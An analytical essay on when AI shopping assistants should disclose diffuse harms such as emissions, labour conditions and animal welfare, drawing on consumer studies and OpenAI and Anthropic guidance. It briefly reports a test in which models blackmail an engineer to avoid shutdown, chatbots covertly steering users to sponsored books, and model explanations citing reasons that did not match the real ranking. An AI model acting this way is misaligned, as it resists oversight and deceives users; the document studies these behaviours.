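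The part of ANIMA most relevant to diffuse harms tests whether a model notices large harms to animals when the question doesn't mention them. On that measure, the model trained on documents about animals did slightly worse than the one trained on conversations. But models trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned people. If that holds for larger models, a developer might not need separate documents to teach compassion for animals and for people.

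Brazilek and Tidmarsh wanted the model to associate compassion with good results, so the documents consistently portray compassionate choices as more efficient and innovative. This is a concern because a shopping assistant that learned this association might tell a student that the greener laptop is also the better one when it isn't.

Anthropic has used a similar method on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the company's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In a test where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of this material was specifically about blackmail.

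They also compared ways of training on examples. Training a model on about 10,000 cases in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation only reduced its rate of misconduct across three tests from 22% to 15%. Using the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF to choose the examples worked even less well, which the researchers attributed to that model being poor at judging proper behaviour in such situations. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. Similarly, a developer might get better results by training on explanations of when 50 kilograms of CO2 should decide between two laptops than on thousands of examples of greener recommendations. Nobody has tested this, and the findings may not carry over, because blackmail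 is a dramatic, direct harm that a model can hardly overlook.

The two studies had different results on how long the effect lasts. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived later reinforcement learning. But that training aimed to make the model harmless, so it was unlikely to undo them. The later examples in the animal study had nothing to do with compassion. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may also matter, since they added their documents to a model that had already learned to be an assistant. A shopping assistant would probably later be trained on ratings from satisfied customers. If those customers prefer answers that don't mention emissions, this training could gradually undo what the documents taught.

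Whoever writes the training documents chooses the values they teach. Anthropic does this for Claude through its constitution. In the animal study, a small research group called Compassion Aligned Machine Learning did it with philanthropic funding. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that the same technique can instil bad values, and call for developers to disclose such training and involve a range of stakeholders in choosing what to encode. A clothing company could commission documents about its own factories, and a shopper couldn't tell from a recommendation whether a few thousand such documents had influenced it.

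## What users want to be told and what they do with it

A shopper who can't see what shaped a recommendation can ask the assistant, or the assistant can explain without being asked. It could disclose four things.

| What the assistant discloses | What it could tell a student about a laptop |
|---|---|
| The harm | Making and using this laptop emits about 300 kilograms of CO2 |
| How uncertain the estimate is | The official figure is probably between 150 and 600 kilograms |
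| How it weighed the harm | Price and battery life decided the ranking, and emissions played no part |
| Who paid | The manufacturer paid for this laptop to appear on the list |

A user may want to be told some of these things but not others. For example, someone who doesn't care about the climate still has good reason to want to know who paid. A user who cares a lot about the climate may assume that an assistant that quotes a footprint also took it into account, and only a statement about the weighting would correct them.

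### Caring about a harm and wanting to hear about it

Many shoppers say they care about the harms behind products, but they care about different ones. *Search Changes Consumers' Minds* (van der Sluis and Azzopardi, 2025) cites a survey of 249 German consumers that classed 54% as ethically minded and the rest as mainly interested in price or value for money. The ethically minded group cared most often about animals, then about workers and human rights, then about the environment. In a survey of 364 consumers in Portugal, 31% named labour and human rights, 23% the environment, 17% animals, and 27% all three. An assistant that mentioned only carbon footprints, because they are the easiest harm to quantify, would leave out what many of these people cared about most.

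Some people who care about a harm still don't want to hear about it. *Willful Ignorance* (Lusk, 2017) describes an internet survey of 1,000 people in Oklahoma that Lusk ran with Eryn Bell and Bailey Norwood. About a third admitted to deliberately staying ignorant of how farmers raise pigs. Given a choice between a picture of how farms house pregnant pigs and a blank screen, a third chose the blank screen. Farmer's Weekly's *Animal welfare* mentions a Dutch study in which about 27% of consumers admitted to ignoring facts about meat production, even though they thought people ought to be concerned about the ethics of animal farming.

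The nearest evidence on uncertainty comes from people using a search engine. Van der Sluis and Azzopardi asked 308 shoppers to look up ethical information about something they were about to buy, and 185 of the 315 comments on the task described trouble finding or understanding that information. Some participants didn't believe what brands wrote about themselves, and one said they had no time after work to cross-check sources. These shoppers wanted information they could trust, which isn't quite the same as wanting a range. A student might find "between 150 and 600 kilograms" honest, or might conclude that the assistant doesn't know.

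Most of the evidence on the assistant's reasons and on who paid comes from experiments in which people chose a product. It helps to understand first why people who care about a harm so often don't ask about it.

### Information people would use but don't request

Willful ignorance means avoiding information that people would act on if they had it. To detect it, researchers have to measure both whether people ask for information and whether they use it when they have it. Ehrich and Irwin (2005), in *Willful Ignorance in the Request for Product Attribute Information*, found that people didn't ask for ethical information they would have used.

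*Willful ignorance*, a dissertation on the same subject, describes such a test, which compares people's requests for ethical information with their choices in a conjoint task. In that task, people evaluate products that differ in several features, and the researcher calculates how much each feature mattered. A shopper might rate a T-shirt much lower when the description mentions forced labour, but not request the labour information when it is optional. That shopper cares about the workers but avoids learning about them. Across three studies, the people who cared most about an issue were especially likely to avoid information about it, apparently to avoid getting angry, whereas people in the Oklahoma survey wanted to avoid feeling guilty.

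An assistant can't assume that a user who doesn't mention a purchase's harms is indifferent to them. A request for a soft black T-shirt could come from someone who has never thought about garment workers, or from someone who finds the subject upsetting and would rather not discuss it.

Some apparent avoidance of information is only reluctance to make an effort. *When do people exploit moral wiggle room?* describes a laboratory market in which purchases affected other people or paid for carbon offsets. Participants didn't strategically avoid learning about these effects when the information was free. When it had a very small cost, they did, but only where they could have helped the other person a lot at little expense. In other situations, they were openly selfish or openly generous.

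That result seems to conflict with people choosing blank screens in Oklahoma, since looking at a picture was free too. But a picture of a pregnant sow in a crate is unpleasant in itself, and people may look away from it for the same reason they look away from surgery. A sentence about a laptop's emissions is more like the number in the laboratory market, so the pig experiments may overstate how much users would mind reading one.

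People's wish not to know can also be fairly weak. Serra-Garcia and Szech (2019) found in *The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance* that people would pay to avoid learning about a chance to donate, but demand for ignorance changed by about 50% when a small financial incentive switched from negative to positive.

People also avoid information selectively. According to *Unpalatable truths*, a series of studies in Britain and the United States, people who were more committed to eating meat closed internet pop-ups about the minds of food animals sooner than other people did, but treated pop-ups about the minds of pets much as everyone else did. They avoided the facts that challenged their eating meat, which are also the facts an assistant would raise when someone asks for a recipe.

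### Belittling the people who ask

Zane, Irwin and Walker Reczek (2016), in *Do less ethical consumers denigrate more ethical consumers?*, examined how willful ignorance affects people afterwards. Ohio State University's *The ugly consumer* (2016) describes the experiments. In the first, 147 students evaluated four brands of jeans that differed in style, wash, price and a fourth feature, which was whether the company used child labour for some students and delivery time for the others. The researchers told the students that, because time was short, they could each see only two of the four features.

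More than 85% of the students who could have found out about child labour didn't, according to GBH's *Do These Jeans Make Me Look Unethical?* (2016). That figure alone is weak evidence that they were avoiding the information, because each student could choose only two of four features to learn about. A student who wanted to know the style and the price had no choice left for child labour, and someone choosing at random would have skipped it half the time. An assistant's answer can include more than two facts, so it wouldn't force this trade-off.

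The same students then gave their opinions of various kinds of shopper, supposedly for market research. Those who had skipped the child labour information rated people who research a clothing company's labour practices as odd, boring and less fashionable. Students who had skipped delivery times showed no such hostility to people who check them, so the moral content of the labour information must have mattered.

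Two follow-up experiments support the explanation that people felt threatened. In one, willfully ignorant participants who took the chance to send money to charity by clicking a button no longer judged ethical shoppers harshly. In the other, people chose a backpack without considering the environment, belittled shoppers who did consider it, and were then less likely to support an online "Think Green Pledge". Leaving a harm out of an answer may therefore weaken the user's support for addressing it, at least if the user knows that they chose not to look.

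*Good Intentions*, by Reczek, Irwin and Zane, advises companies to provide ethical information at the moment of purchase, so that shoppers don't have to look for it, and to avoid comparing more ethical shoppers with less ethical ones. An assistant is well placed to do the first. The second rules out a line such as "most people who care about workers choose this one", because a user who was going to buy the cheaper shirt might resent the comparison.

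### Meat in the laboratory and the canteen

Most of these experiments measured opinions or hypothetical choices. Epperson and Gerster (2026), in *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, also used records of what people bought at university canteens. They asked participants how much they would pay to receive or avoid information about how animals live on intensive farms, then measured how the information affected their meal choices.

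In an earlier version of the study (Epperson 2021, *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics*), about 30% of participants preferred not to receive the information, even when it was free. Among those who received it, the share choosing meat fell by about 12 percentage points in the laboratory and by 6 to 9 points in the canteens. The people who wanted to avoid the information seemed to respond to it most, though Epperson called the evidence for this only suggestive.

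If avoiders do respond most, offering information only to people who want it loses much of its effect. Suppose the information makes avoiders 20 points less likely to choose meat and everyone else 8.6 points less likely. These two figures are invented, but together they would produce the 12-point average. Giving the information only to the 70% who want it would then reduce meat choices across the whole group by about 6 points, half of what telling everyone would achieve. An assistant that waits for questions could therefore have a much smaller effect than one that volunteers the information.

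The canteen effect didn't last. In the 2021 version, it came mainly from the first days and was statistically indistinguishable from zero after about a week. The published version puts the limit at two weeks. This is a serious problem for a leaflet or a school visit, but less so for an assistant, which can give the information when the user is about to choose. A student buys a laptop once every few years, so a fact about its emissions has to influence them for only a few minutes. Recipes are harder because an assistant that helps with dinner every night would have to repeat itself, and a single showing isn't enough evidence to know whether the tenth reminder would work as well as the first or just annoy people.

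### Telling people about coffee and hotels

An assistant that decides to mention a harm still has to choose the words. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) tested how much the wording matters. Their 529 participants chose either an instant coffee or a hotel in Vienna.

Participants first chose and ranked the features they wanted, such as a dark roast or a pool. A program then showed each person four options that matched their most important preferences equally well. Two had a sustainability feature, which was greener packaging for the coffee and an environmental certificate for the hotels, and two did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a two-sentence explanation for every option. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions:

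- In the baseline version, the explanations covered only the participant's preferences.
- In the plain version, the explanations for the two greener options also named the sustainability feature, for example by mentioning a coffee's recycled packaging.
- In the framing version, they described the feature's benefit. Buyers of the coffee would "help reduce landfill waste".
- In the social-norm version, they described what other customers did. People browsing similar coffees had "widely chosen this product for its recyclable packaging".

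After choosing, participants answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings below are adjusted for differences between the groups.

| Measure | Baseline | Plain | Framing | Social norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a greener option | 51% | 54% | 69% | 67% |
| Impact of the sustainability information | 4.01 | 5.21 | 5.68 | 5.34 |
| Usefulness of the explanation for choosing | 5.34 | 5.81 | 5.84 | 5.74 |
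| Difficulty of choosing | 3.60 | 3.39 | 2.76 | 3.20 |
| Satisfaction with the choice | 5.78 | 5.85 | 5.85 | 5.82 |

Two of the four options were greener, so random choice would give 50%, which suggests the baseline group ignored a feature it hadn't heard about. Participants who got the plain version found the explanations more useful than the baseline group did, but chose greener options hardly more often. Framing raised the share of greener choices by 18 points, and social norms raised it by 16. The pattern was similar for a jar of coffee and a hotel room, and it held after the researchers controlled for how much each person valued nature.

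Training an assistant on people's ratings of its explanations could therefore lead it to add a sentence about environmental impact that users like but few act on.

Halimeh and colleagues' conclusion that merely disclosing the information doesn't change choices is a little too strong, because plain disclosure could have a useful effect that their study was too small to detect. Their odds ratio for the plain version has a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.77. Applied to the baseline of 51%, this corresponds to anything from about 41% to about 65% choosing a greener option. But the plain version did significantly worse than either of the others. Participants who got it noticed the sustainability content about as often as those who got the other two, so inattention doesn't explain the difference.

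A more likely explanation is that the framing version told people something new. Few travellers know what a Green Key certificate is. The plain version only named it, while the framing version explained that such a hotel "actively reduces environmental harm". To someone who has never heard of Green Key, the framing version contains more information, although the researchers describe the two as presentations of the same content. An assistant may be able to get part of the benefit just by explaining what a label means. It would have to avoid exaggerating, as the framing version did when it credited the hotel with helping to preserve the planet for future generations.

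The social-norm version has a worse problem, because the model had no sales figures and the brand names were fictional. Halimeh and colleagues instructed it to report what similar customers "actually did", but gave it only the participant's preferences and the product's features. They checked the explanations' sustainability claims against the packaging and certificates, and 99.2% passed, but that check didn't cover whether other customers had chosen the product. So the 67% shows the effect a claim about other shoppers can have when people believe it, and an honest assistant could make such a claim only if it had the data.

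The explanations did not reliably show the program's weighting. They cited packaging or a certificate as a reason for the recommendation, but the program scored products only on how well they matched the participant's preferences, and always included two greener ones. Participants found an explanation more useful when it gave a sustainability reason, which suggests that they value hearing such reasons, but they could not tell whether the reason was the real one.

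Several features of the experiment probably made greener choices easier than they are in a shop. Participants saw no prices or familiar brands and didn't pay for anything. Text alone had a much weaker effect in a pilot, so all three sustainability versions also put a green badge on the greener options, which an assistant that answers in plain text can't do. Participants also saw the explanations only once. Halimeh and colleagues note that nudges often have much smaller effects in large real-world programmes than in academic studies. A student who has to pay 100 euros more for the greener laptop would surely be harder to persuade than someone choosing between two equally good coffees.

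### Ten minutes of searching

Shoppers could also look for the information themselves. Van der Sluis and Azzopardi studied 308 people who were each about to spend around 100 dollars or more, over half of them on electronics. The researchers assigned each person one of eight topics, such as labour conditions or environmental impact, and asked them to spend about ten minutes researching it for the product they planned to buy.

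On average, people rated their topic's importance at 2.57 before the search and 2.90 after it. The increase didn't depend on how ethically minded they were or how many searches they made. People changed their minds more when they realized they had been missing something relevant to their decision, and when they thought the information was easy to find and understand. Realizing they had missed something had the largest effect on people who had shown the least interest in ethical shopping. One of them wrote, "I didn't think it would matter to me", and now preferred to buy from the company they had looked up.

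This is encouraging because an assistant can do in seconds the searching that put many participants off. It also offers an alternative to the willful-ignorance account. Some people don't ask about seamstresses because they would rather not know, but others have never thought to ask.

Yet the study measured how important people said a topic was, not what they bought. It had no control group that searched for something else, and the researchers paid people to search. Participants may have felt a little awkward saying they cared less about labour conditions after reading about them for ten minutes at a researcher's request. The two factors explained only about 10% of the variation in how much people's ratings changed. Van der Sluis and Azzopardi themselves call ethical shopping only partly an information problem, because price, quality and budgets usually matter more.

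### A null result for green sneakers

In one small experiment, stressing a product's environmental benefits in an AI recommendation did not significantly change people's intention to buy it. For the master's thesis *From Recommendations to Well-Being*, Gama (2026) asked 111 people to imagine that a shop's AI system had recommended a pair of sneakers. One group read that the sneakers used recycled materials, had a much smaller carbon footprint and came with carbon-neutral delivery. The other read that they were an affordable, comfortable best-seller with good customer ratings. On a 7-point scale, the average intention to buy was 5.12 in the first group and 5.00 in the second (p = .82).

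The comparison group also got very good reasons to buy, so this result isn't evidence that sustainability information has no effect. If anything, it suggests that being green appealed to people about as much as being cheap, comfortable and popular. With groups of 55 and 56, the difference could also plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.4 points in favour of the best-seller to 0.6 in favour of the green pair.

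The measurements have problems as well. Gama recruited people through social media and personal contacts, and nobody talked to an actual assistant or bought anything. The purchase questions listed in the thesis are about "sustainable products" recommended by the AI, which would make little sense to someone who had just read about a best-seller. People who trusted the recommendation more said they were more likely to buy, whichever version they read. But liking the sneakers may also make people trust the recommendation more, so this doesn't show that building trust would sell greener sneakers.

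### Who paid for the recommendation

A much larger experiment, with better incentives, tested paid promotion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book they expected to receive. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in five ways. The chatbots ran on five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and results were similar across models.

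Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the same choice again. To measure detection, they asked people whether they had noticed any bias and which books it favoured. Each person was scored on the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias, and the detection score is the average across people.

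| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
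| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Labels made little difference. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% wasn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. Even with a warning at the start and a label on every sponsored book, most people either didn't notice the steering or couldn't say which books it favoured. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it with the chatbot's arguments.

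The effect may be smaller for purchases that matter more. Only 30% to 39% of participants kept their book when they could have a dollar instead, so most can't have wanted it much. It is easier to talk someone into a book like that than into an 800-euro laptop.

Disclosing uncertainty helps users only if the assistant does it evenly across products. Sponsored books sold best in conversations where the chatbot attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. A shopping assistant could do the same and mislead users with accurate statements, for example by warning that a rival laptop's footprint is "only a rough estimate" while giving the sponsor's equally rough figure without comment.

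### Saying, asking, choosing and endorsing

These studies use four measures of what people want, and the measures often give conflicting results. A developer who wants to give users what they want has to decide which measure to rely on.

Surveys can ask people about anything, including choices they have never faced. A survey can ask about spinning mills, for example, while a shop that doesn't know who spun its yarn can't offer shoppers a choice between them. People can also answer calmly, away from a checkout page. But it is easy to say that one cares, and respondents may give the answer that makes them look good. Whether a survey counted the Dutch consumers who ignored information about meat, but believed that people should be concerned, as wanting disclosure would depend on whether it asked about their principles or their habits.

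An assistant that mentions diffuse harms only when asked respects users' time and their right not to think about pig farms while planning dinner. It also avoids presuming to know their values better than they do. But this approach misses two groups who might make good use of the information: people who care but avoid it, and people who don't know there is anything to ask. A person can reasonably decide that they have enough to be angry about, so avoidance isn't necessarily a mistake that an assistant should correct. Epperson and Gerster's avoiders changed their meals when they got the information, which shows that it affected them but not that they were glad to have it.

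Economists tend to trust choices because choosing one thing means giving up another. A student who pays 20 euros more for a shirt from a factory with decent hours isn't just being polite to a researcher. But for an assistant, relying on choices is partly circular, since its own wording affects them. In the coffee and hotel experiment, people with similar preferences chose a greener option 54% of the time after one wording and 69% after another, so the two rates can't both measure what they wanted beforehand. Similarly, a chatbot talked 61% of people into choosing sponsored books, which doesn't show that it served their preferences. Choices are better evidence when people know the relevant facts and nobody is pushing them, which is hard to arrange when the assistant supplies the facts.

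The alternative is to ask what people endorse afterwards, once they know what they bought and how the assistant steered them. In principle, this avoids the problem of persuasion. In the book experiment, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points after they learned about the promotion, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. For those people, the original choice was a poor guide to what they wanted. The hindsight ratings in the earlier television experiment rest on the same idea.

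But people can come to endorse choices that weren't selected to suit them. The sponsored books were chosen at random, yet most people who had kept one still kept it after learning the truth. They may have been happy with it, or reluctant to admit that a chatbot had fooled them. The backpack experiment suggests a similar problem. People who had ignored the environment and belittled those who considered it were less willing to support it later, so asking them whether they were content with their choice would partly measure the effect of having made it. The way researchers explain the experiment matters too. Participants who had seen "Sponsored" labels all along reacted to the final explanation as strongly as those who had seen none, possibly because it described the experiment as a study of manipulation.

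To decide what an assistant should disclose, it would be more useful to ask people whether they endorse the disclosure than whether they endorse the purchase. After some users had bought a laptop, a developer could tell them what the assistant knew about its emissions, how it had weighed them and whether anyone had paid for the recommendation, then ask which of these facts they would have wanted beforehand. Someone who kept the laptop might still say they should have been told about the payment. The developer would also hear from people who hadn't known what to ask, and those who preferred not to know could say so with some idea of what they were declining.

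Users' answers would still depend on when they were asked. Someone who has just learned from an assistant how intensive farms keep pigs may be glad it told them, but two weeks later, when the information no longer affects what they eat, they may wish it hadn't.

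## When an assistant should mention a harm or act on it

A student who asks for a laptop hasn't asked about the climate. The case for an assistant bringing it up anyway has four premises:

1. The harm is real in expectation, so choosing differently would reduce it on average.
2. The assistant can estimate the harm well enough to compare the options.
3. The user would count the harm as relevant, or owes it some attention even if they wouldn't.
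4. Mentioning it costs little.

According to the inefficacy objection, a single purchase does no harm in expectation, but this argument is weak for goods that many producers sell to millions of people. A better objection is that avoiding a purchase can harm workers, for example by putting a seamstress out of work. An assistant can respond by raising a harm only when it knows which choice is better. It can raise emissions, because an extra tonne of CO2 does damage on average, but it can raise long factory hours only if it can recommend a better factory.

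Often the assistant can't estimate the harm. For example, it knows almost nothing about pay in most sewing factories, and a mistaken note can lead buyers to choose the worse product or damage a decent company's reputation. But an estimate only has to be good enough for the decision. An assistant whose figures are off by a factor of two can still be confident that a bean stew causes fewer emissions than a beef stew. When it can't tell which option is better, it has no comparison to offer and can say so if the user asks.

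Relevance is harder to establish. A laptop affects strangers through emissions, mining waste, the taxes its maker avoids and much else, so an assistant that mentions only emissions has decided which strangers the user should think about. An assistant that ranks laptops by price, battery and screen has also made a selection. Assistants can make these selections less arbitrary by mentioning only large harms of the kinds that many people say they care about.

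The claim that users owe a harm some attention is more contentious. A driver whose car alarm keeps the street awake can't reasonably complain when a neighbour mentions it, but the neighbour is defending their own sleep, while the assistant works for the driver. Still, the victims of a diffuse harm can't raise it with the user themselves. That may justify the assistant in mentioning it once, but not in repeating it every week or making the decision for the user.

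### What one line costs

If a 20-word note takes five seconds to read and the reader's time is worth 20 euros an hour, reading it costs about 2.8 cents. The note's benefit is the chance that it makes the reader switch, multiplied by the damage that switching prevents. The figures in the table are based on the German damage estimate of 300 euros per tonne of CO2 and the assumption that 67% of the saving remains after the market responds.

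| Choice | Emissions saved by switching | Damage prevented | Share of readers who must switch for the note to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laptops | 50 kg | €10 | 0.3% |
| Beef stew or bean stew | 15 kg | €3 | 0.9% |
| Two T-shirts | 1.2 kg | €0.24 | 12% |

The stew figure is only illustrative, because beef's footprint varies so much between farms. The T-shirt figure is the gap between the two official footprints in *Eco-Amazon*. On these numbers, emissions could justify a comment about laptops but hardly one about T-shirts.

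The main drawback of mentioning a harm is probably that frequent notes teach users to ignore later ones, more than the time each takes to read. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about listed chemicals, and critics complain that the warnings are now so common that people have stopped reading them. An assistant that added a note on emissions to every answer could teach users to skip all its notes, including a warning that a charger overheats. The premise that mentioning a harm has little downside is therefore plausible for an occasional note about a large harm, but much less so for a daily note about a small one.

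### Whose values should decide

An assistant that should mention a harm still needs to know how much weight to give it. Arunasalam and colleagues want the assistant to follow the individual user's values, and point out that matching the public on average isn't enough. If 60% of people would pick a greener product, an assistant that picked it at random 60% of the time would match its user's preference only 52% of the time on average. They suggest that assistants ask users about their values, remember the answers and show when values affect a task. None of the six models they studied gave an obvious warning that values were involved, and only two occasionally asked a question, such as how much to tip.

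This approach leaves users in charge of their own money and doesn't impose one company's morals on everyone. But it counts strangers only as far as the user cares about them, so a seamstress gets no weight when the user is indifferent. Arunasalam and colleagues acknowledge that it also gives no clear answer when several users share a task, as when a vegetarian and a steak lover ask for a dinner plan.

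An assistant could instead give third parties weight of their own. Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse argued in 2022 that AI ethics should take account of how AI affects animals. A bull in a bullfight suffers just as much whether or not the tourist watching minds. It is hard to decide who should set the weights. A developer that builds a carbon price into an assistant applies that price to millions of people who never voted on it. The developer can limit the problem by publishing the weight and keeping it close to a public estimate of the damage from carbon emissions.

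A third view is that the assistant should disclose the harm and leave the choice to the user. OpenAI's rules for its models come close to this. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) sums up the company's position as warning people who are about to do something foolish, but letting them do it. An assistant that discloses the harm doesn't have to guess the user's values or override them. But disclosure protects the victims, such as the bull in a bullfight, only if the user reads the note and acts on it.

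Many economists prefer to leave diffuse harms to taxes and law. In 1920, Arthur Pigou argued for taxing activities according to the harm they do to others, so that prices reflect that harm. More than 3,000 American economists signed a 2019 statement in favour of a carbon tax. Sinnott-Armstrong similarly ended his discussion of the Sunday driver by arguing that individuals should press governments to act. If a tax covered the full damage from emissions, an assistant that compared laptops by price would already be weighing their emissions, and giving them extra weight would count them twice.

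For flights within Europe, airlines need a permit for each tonne they emit. Permits sold at auction for an average of about 73 euros in 2025, so the fare already includes about a quarter of the German damage estimate of 300 euros a tonne. An assistant could add the remaining 227 euros, but the EU also caps the number of permits. If one traveller avoids a tonne of emissions, the airline may leave a permit for someone else to use. The EU cancels some surplus permits, which weakens this effect but may not remove it. Choosing a greener flight within Europe could therefore cut total emissions by much less than it cuts the traveller's own footprint.

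That is a good reason to leave some emissions to the law, but it doesn't apply to harms the law leaves out. Nobody taxes the pain that farming causes chickens, and Spain protects bullfighting as cultural heritage. A seamstress in Bangladesh can't vote for the German government that regulates the shop selling her shirts. Waiting for the law to address harms like these may mean doing nothing for a long time.

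### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm now includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and acting with care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected. The climate damage from a laptop is foreseeable, and the people it affects include farmers who lose crops to heat.

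Other parts of the document favour the user's judgment over the model's. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the aim as good judgment that remains faithful to human intent and oversight. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says a model can point out "overlooked consequences" but shouldn't treat its prediction of what a user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The example is an angry email that the sender might regret, not a harm to strangers. In March 2026, OpenAI said that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. An assistant that spent users' money to reduce emissions without being asked would be hard to reconcile with that.

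An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has two examples that are closer to shopping. In one, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The approved answer says adoption can save a life and reduce overpopulation, then gives the advantages of a breeder. The rejected answer lists only ethical and social reasons to adopt, in a tone OpenAI calls overly moralistic. In the other, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first raising ethical questions.

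OpenAI did not want its models to leave out harms entirely. The approved answer about dogs mentions one as a fact among others, to someone who is still comparing options, whereas the user with the tobacco company has already decided. A student asking which laptop to buy is more like the dog owner, which suggests a plain line about emissions would have been acceptable. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the examples are probably still a fair guide.

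OpenAI also instructed models in 2025 to tell users about the side effects of their advice. It probably meant effects that would surprise the user, since the document lists side effects such as spending money, sending emails and deleting files, though a broad reading could include a laptop's emissions. The section on controlling side effects also asked models to prefer actions that cause little disruption to non-users as well as users. That section used to be a rule that nobody could override, but according to Mowshowitz it is now a default that users can explicitly switch off.

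Anthropic addresses harm to strangers more explicitly. In its January 2026 constitution, it asks Claude to weigh the good and bad effects of its actions, including how likely and severe a harm is and how many individuals it affects. It also asks Claude to consider the welfare of any non-human beings whose interests matter morally. But it asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and it lists moralizing when nobody asked as a fault of an over-cautious assistant.

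Anthropic wants Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, but says that Claude's role puts many limits on stepping in to prevent harms nobody has asked it to address. Recommending a laptop doesn't fit neatly into either category, because Claude's advice contributes to emissions that the manufacturer and the buyer cause more directly. Neither company sets a value in euros for a tonne of CO2, and an assistant could mention the laptop's emissions or leave them out without clearly breaking either set of rules.

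### Non-human welfare in the EU's code

The claim that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists non-human welfare as a systemic risk is only partly right. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models carry systemic risk, and the Code's safety chapter describes one way to meet them. The Code's chairs call it a voluntary tool in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

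According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the final version names four systemic risks: cyber attacks, AI that escapes human control, the manipulation of what people think and do, and help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Non-human welfare and the environment appear in an appendix, as examples of other kinds of risk for developers to consider when they look for further systemic risks.

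A developer that follows the Code should therefore consider animals, but has to assess and reduce a risk to them only if it concludes that the risk is systemic. A few bullfight bookings are unlikely to meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market, and the definition refers to effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An assistant that changed what hundreds of millions of people ate would be more likely to pose such a risk.

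### Five ways to respond

An assistant that takes a harm seriously can use it to break a tie between options without telling the user, mention it in one line, ask a question, frame the options to persuade the user, or refuse to help.

An assistant that silently uses emissions to break ties doesn't disadvantage the user if the options really are equal. It has to choose somehow between two laptops with the same price and quality, and emissions are a better basis than alphabetical order. But keeping the rule hidden could be dishonest, and OpenAI told models in 2025 not to pursue goals covertly in ways that materially affect their choices. A developer can meet that concern by publishing the rule, and the assistant can give the true reason when someone asks why it picked that laptop. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, similarly argued that governments should not use a nudge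 they would be unwilling to defend in public.

Exact ties are rare, though, so a developer will be tempted to treat near-ties as ties. If the greener laptop costs 10 euros more, an assistant that favors it is spending the student's money, and a published rule the student has never read doesn't do much to justify that. A one-line note is better, such as "The second laptop costs 10 euros more and probably causes lower emissions." The note is honest if the evidence supports it, and it leaves the decision with the student. Such notes become misleading if the assistant attaches them only to products it wants people to avoid.

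Asking users about their preferences, such as whether the student wants emissions to count, respects them more than guessing does, but it also interrupts them. Someone who has to answer questions about the climate, workers and animals before seeing any laptops may go elsewhere. It makes more sense to ask once and remember the answer, as Arunasalam and colleagues suggest, as long as the user can easily change it.

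Persuasive framing can shift choices much more than plainly naming a feature does, as the experiment with coffee and hotels showed. This is objectionable because framing can bypass a person's judgment. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that nudges which work through flaws in how people decide reduce their control over their own evaluations, whereas rational persuasion doesn't. People often object instead that this kind of nudging is paternalistic, but that objection is weaker because paternalism means steering someone for their own good, and a nudge towards lower emissions mostly benefits other people.

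By that standard, an assistant may explain what a hotel's environmental certificate requires, since that gives the traveller something to reason with. It should not say that choosing the hotel will preserve the planet for future generations, because one booking won't do that. A good intention does little to excuse the exaggeration, because if an assistant may exaggerate for the climate's sake, users have less reason to believe it about anything else.

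Refusing to help is honest, but it treats the user's lawful choice as the assistant's to make. It also does little for the victims, because the student can easily buy the same laptop elsewhere. Refusal makes more sense where the purchase itself is illegal. Attending a cockfight is a federal crime in the United States, so an agent there shouldn't buy a ticket to one.

### Who makes a delegated choice

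All of this assumes that somebody reads the answer. When an agent does the shopping, the user may never see a note, and Bartholomew (2026), in *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, worries that people will lose "personal and ethical authorship". Even a mundane purchase lets them exercise choice and express a judgment, as when they deliberately buy fair-trade coffee. If an agent buys fair-trade coffee by default, the farmers are paid the same, but the drinker hasn't decided to support them.

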